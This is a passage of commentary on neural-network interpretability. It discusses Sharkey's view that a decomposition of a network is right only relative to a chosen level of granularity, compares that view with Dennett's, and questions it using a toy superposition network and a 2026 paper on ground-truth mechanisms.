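Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that a decomposition is right only "for a given amount of decomposition", which researchers can turn up or down. He said that in some sense no decomposition is right, whether it comes from sparse dictionaries or from parameter decomposition, and that the only fundamental truth is the original network. Every method loses some accuracy by dividing a continuous object into discrete pieces, which he accepts in return for explanations people can work with. He still thinks some settings are better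 than others, and offered the two warning signs as a guide.

This is close to Dennett's position, and it fits the evidence from language models better than the claim that there is one correct list of parts. But the argument from continuity is weaker than it seems, because the weights of the five-input superposition network are also continuous and yet divide exactly into five columns. Some networks, or parts of networks, may divide this cleanly, and others only approximately and in several ways. Sharkey's own team still writes about ground-truth mechanisms. Their 2026 paper calls components with all the desired properties "strong candidates" for a network's ground-truth mechanisms, with a reservation about networks beyond the toy scale.
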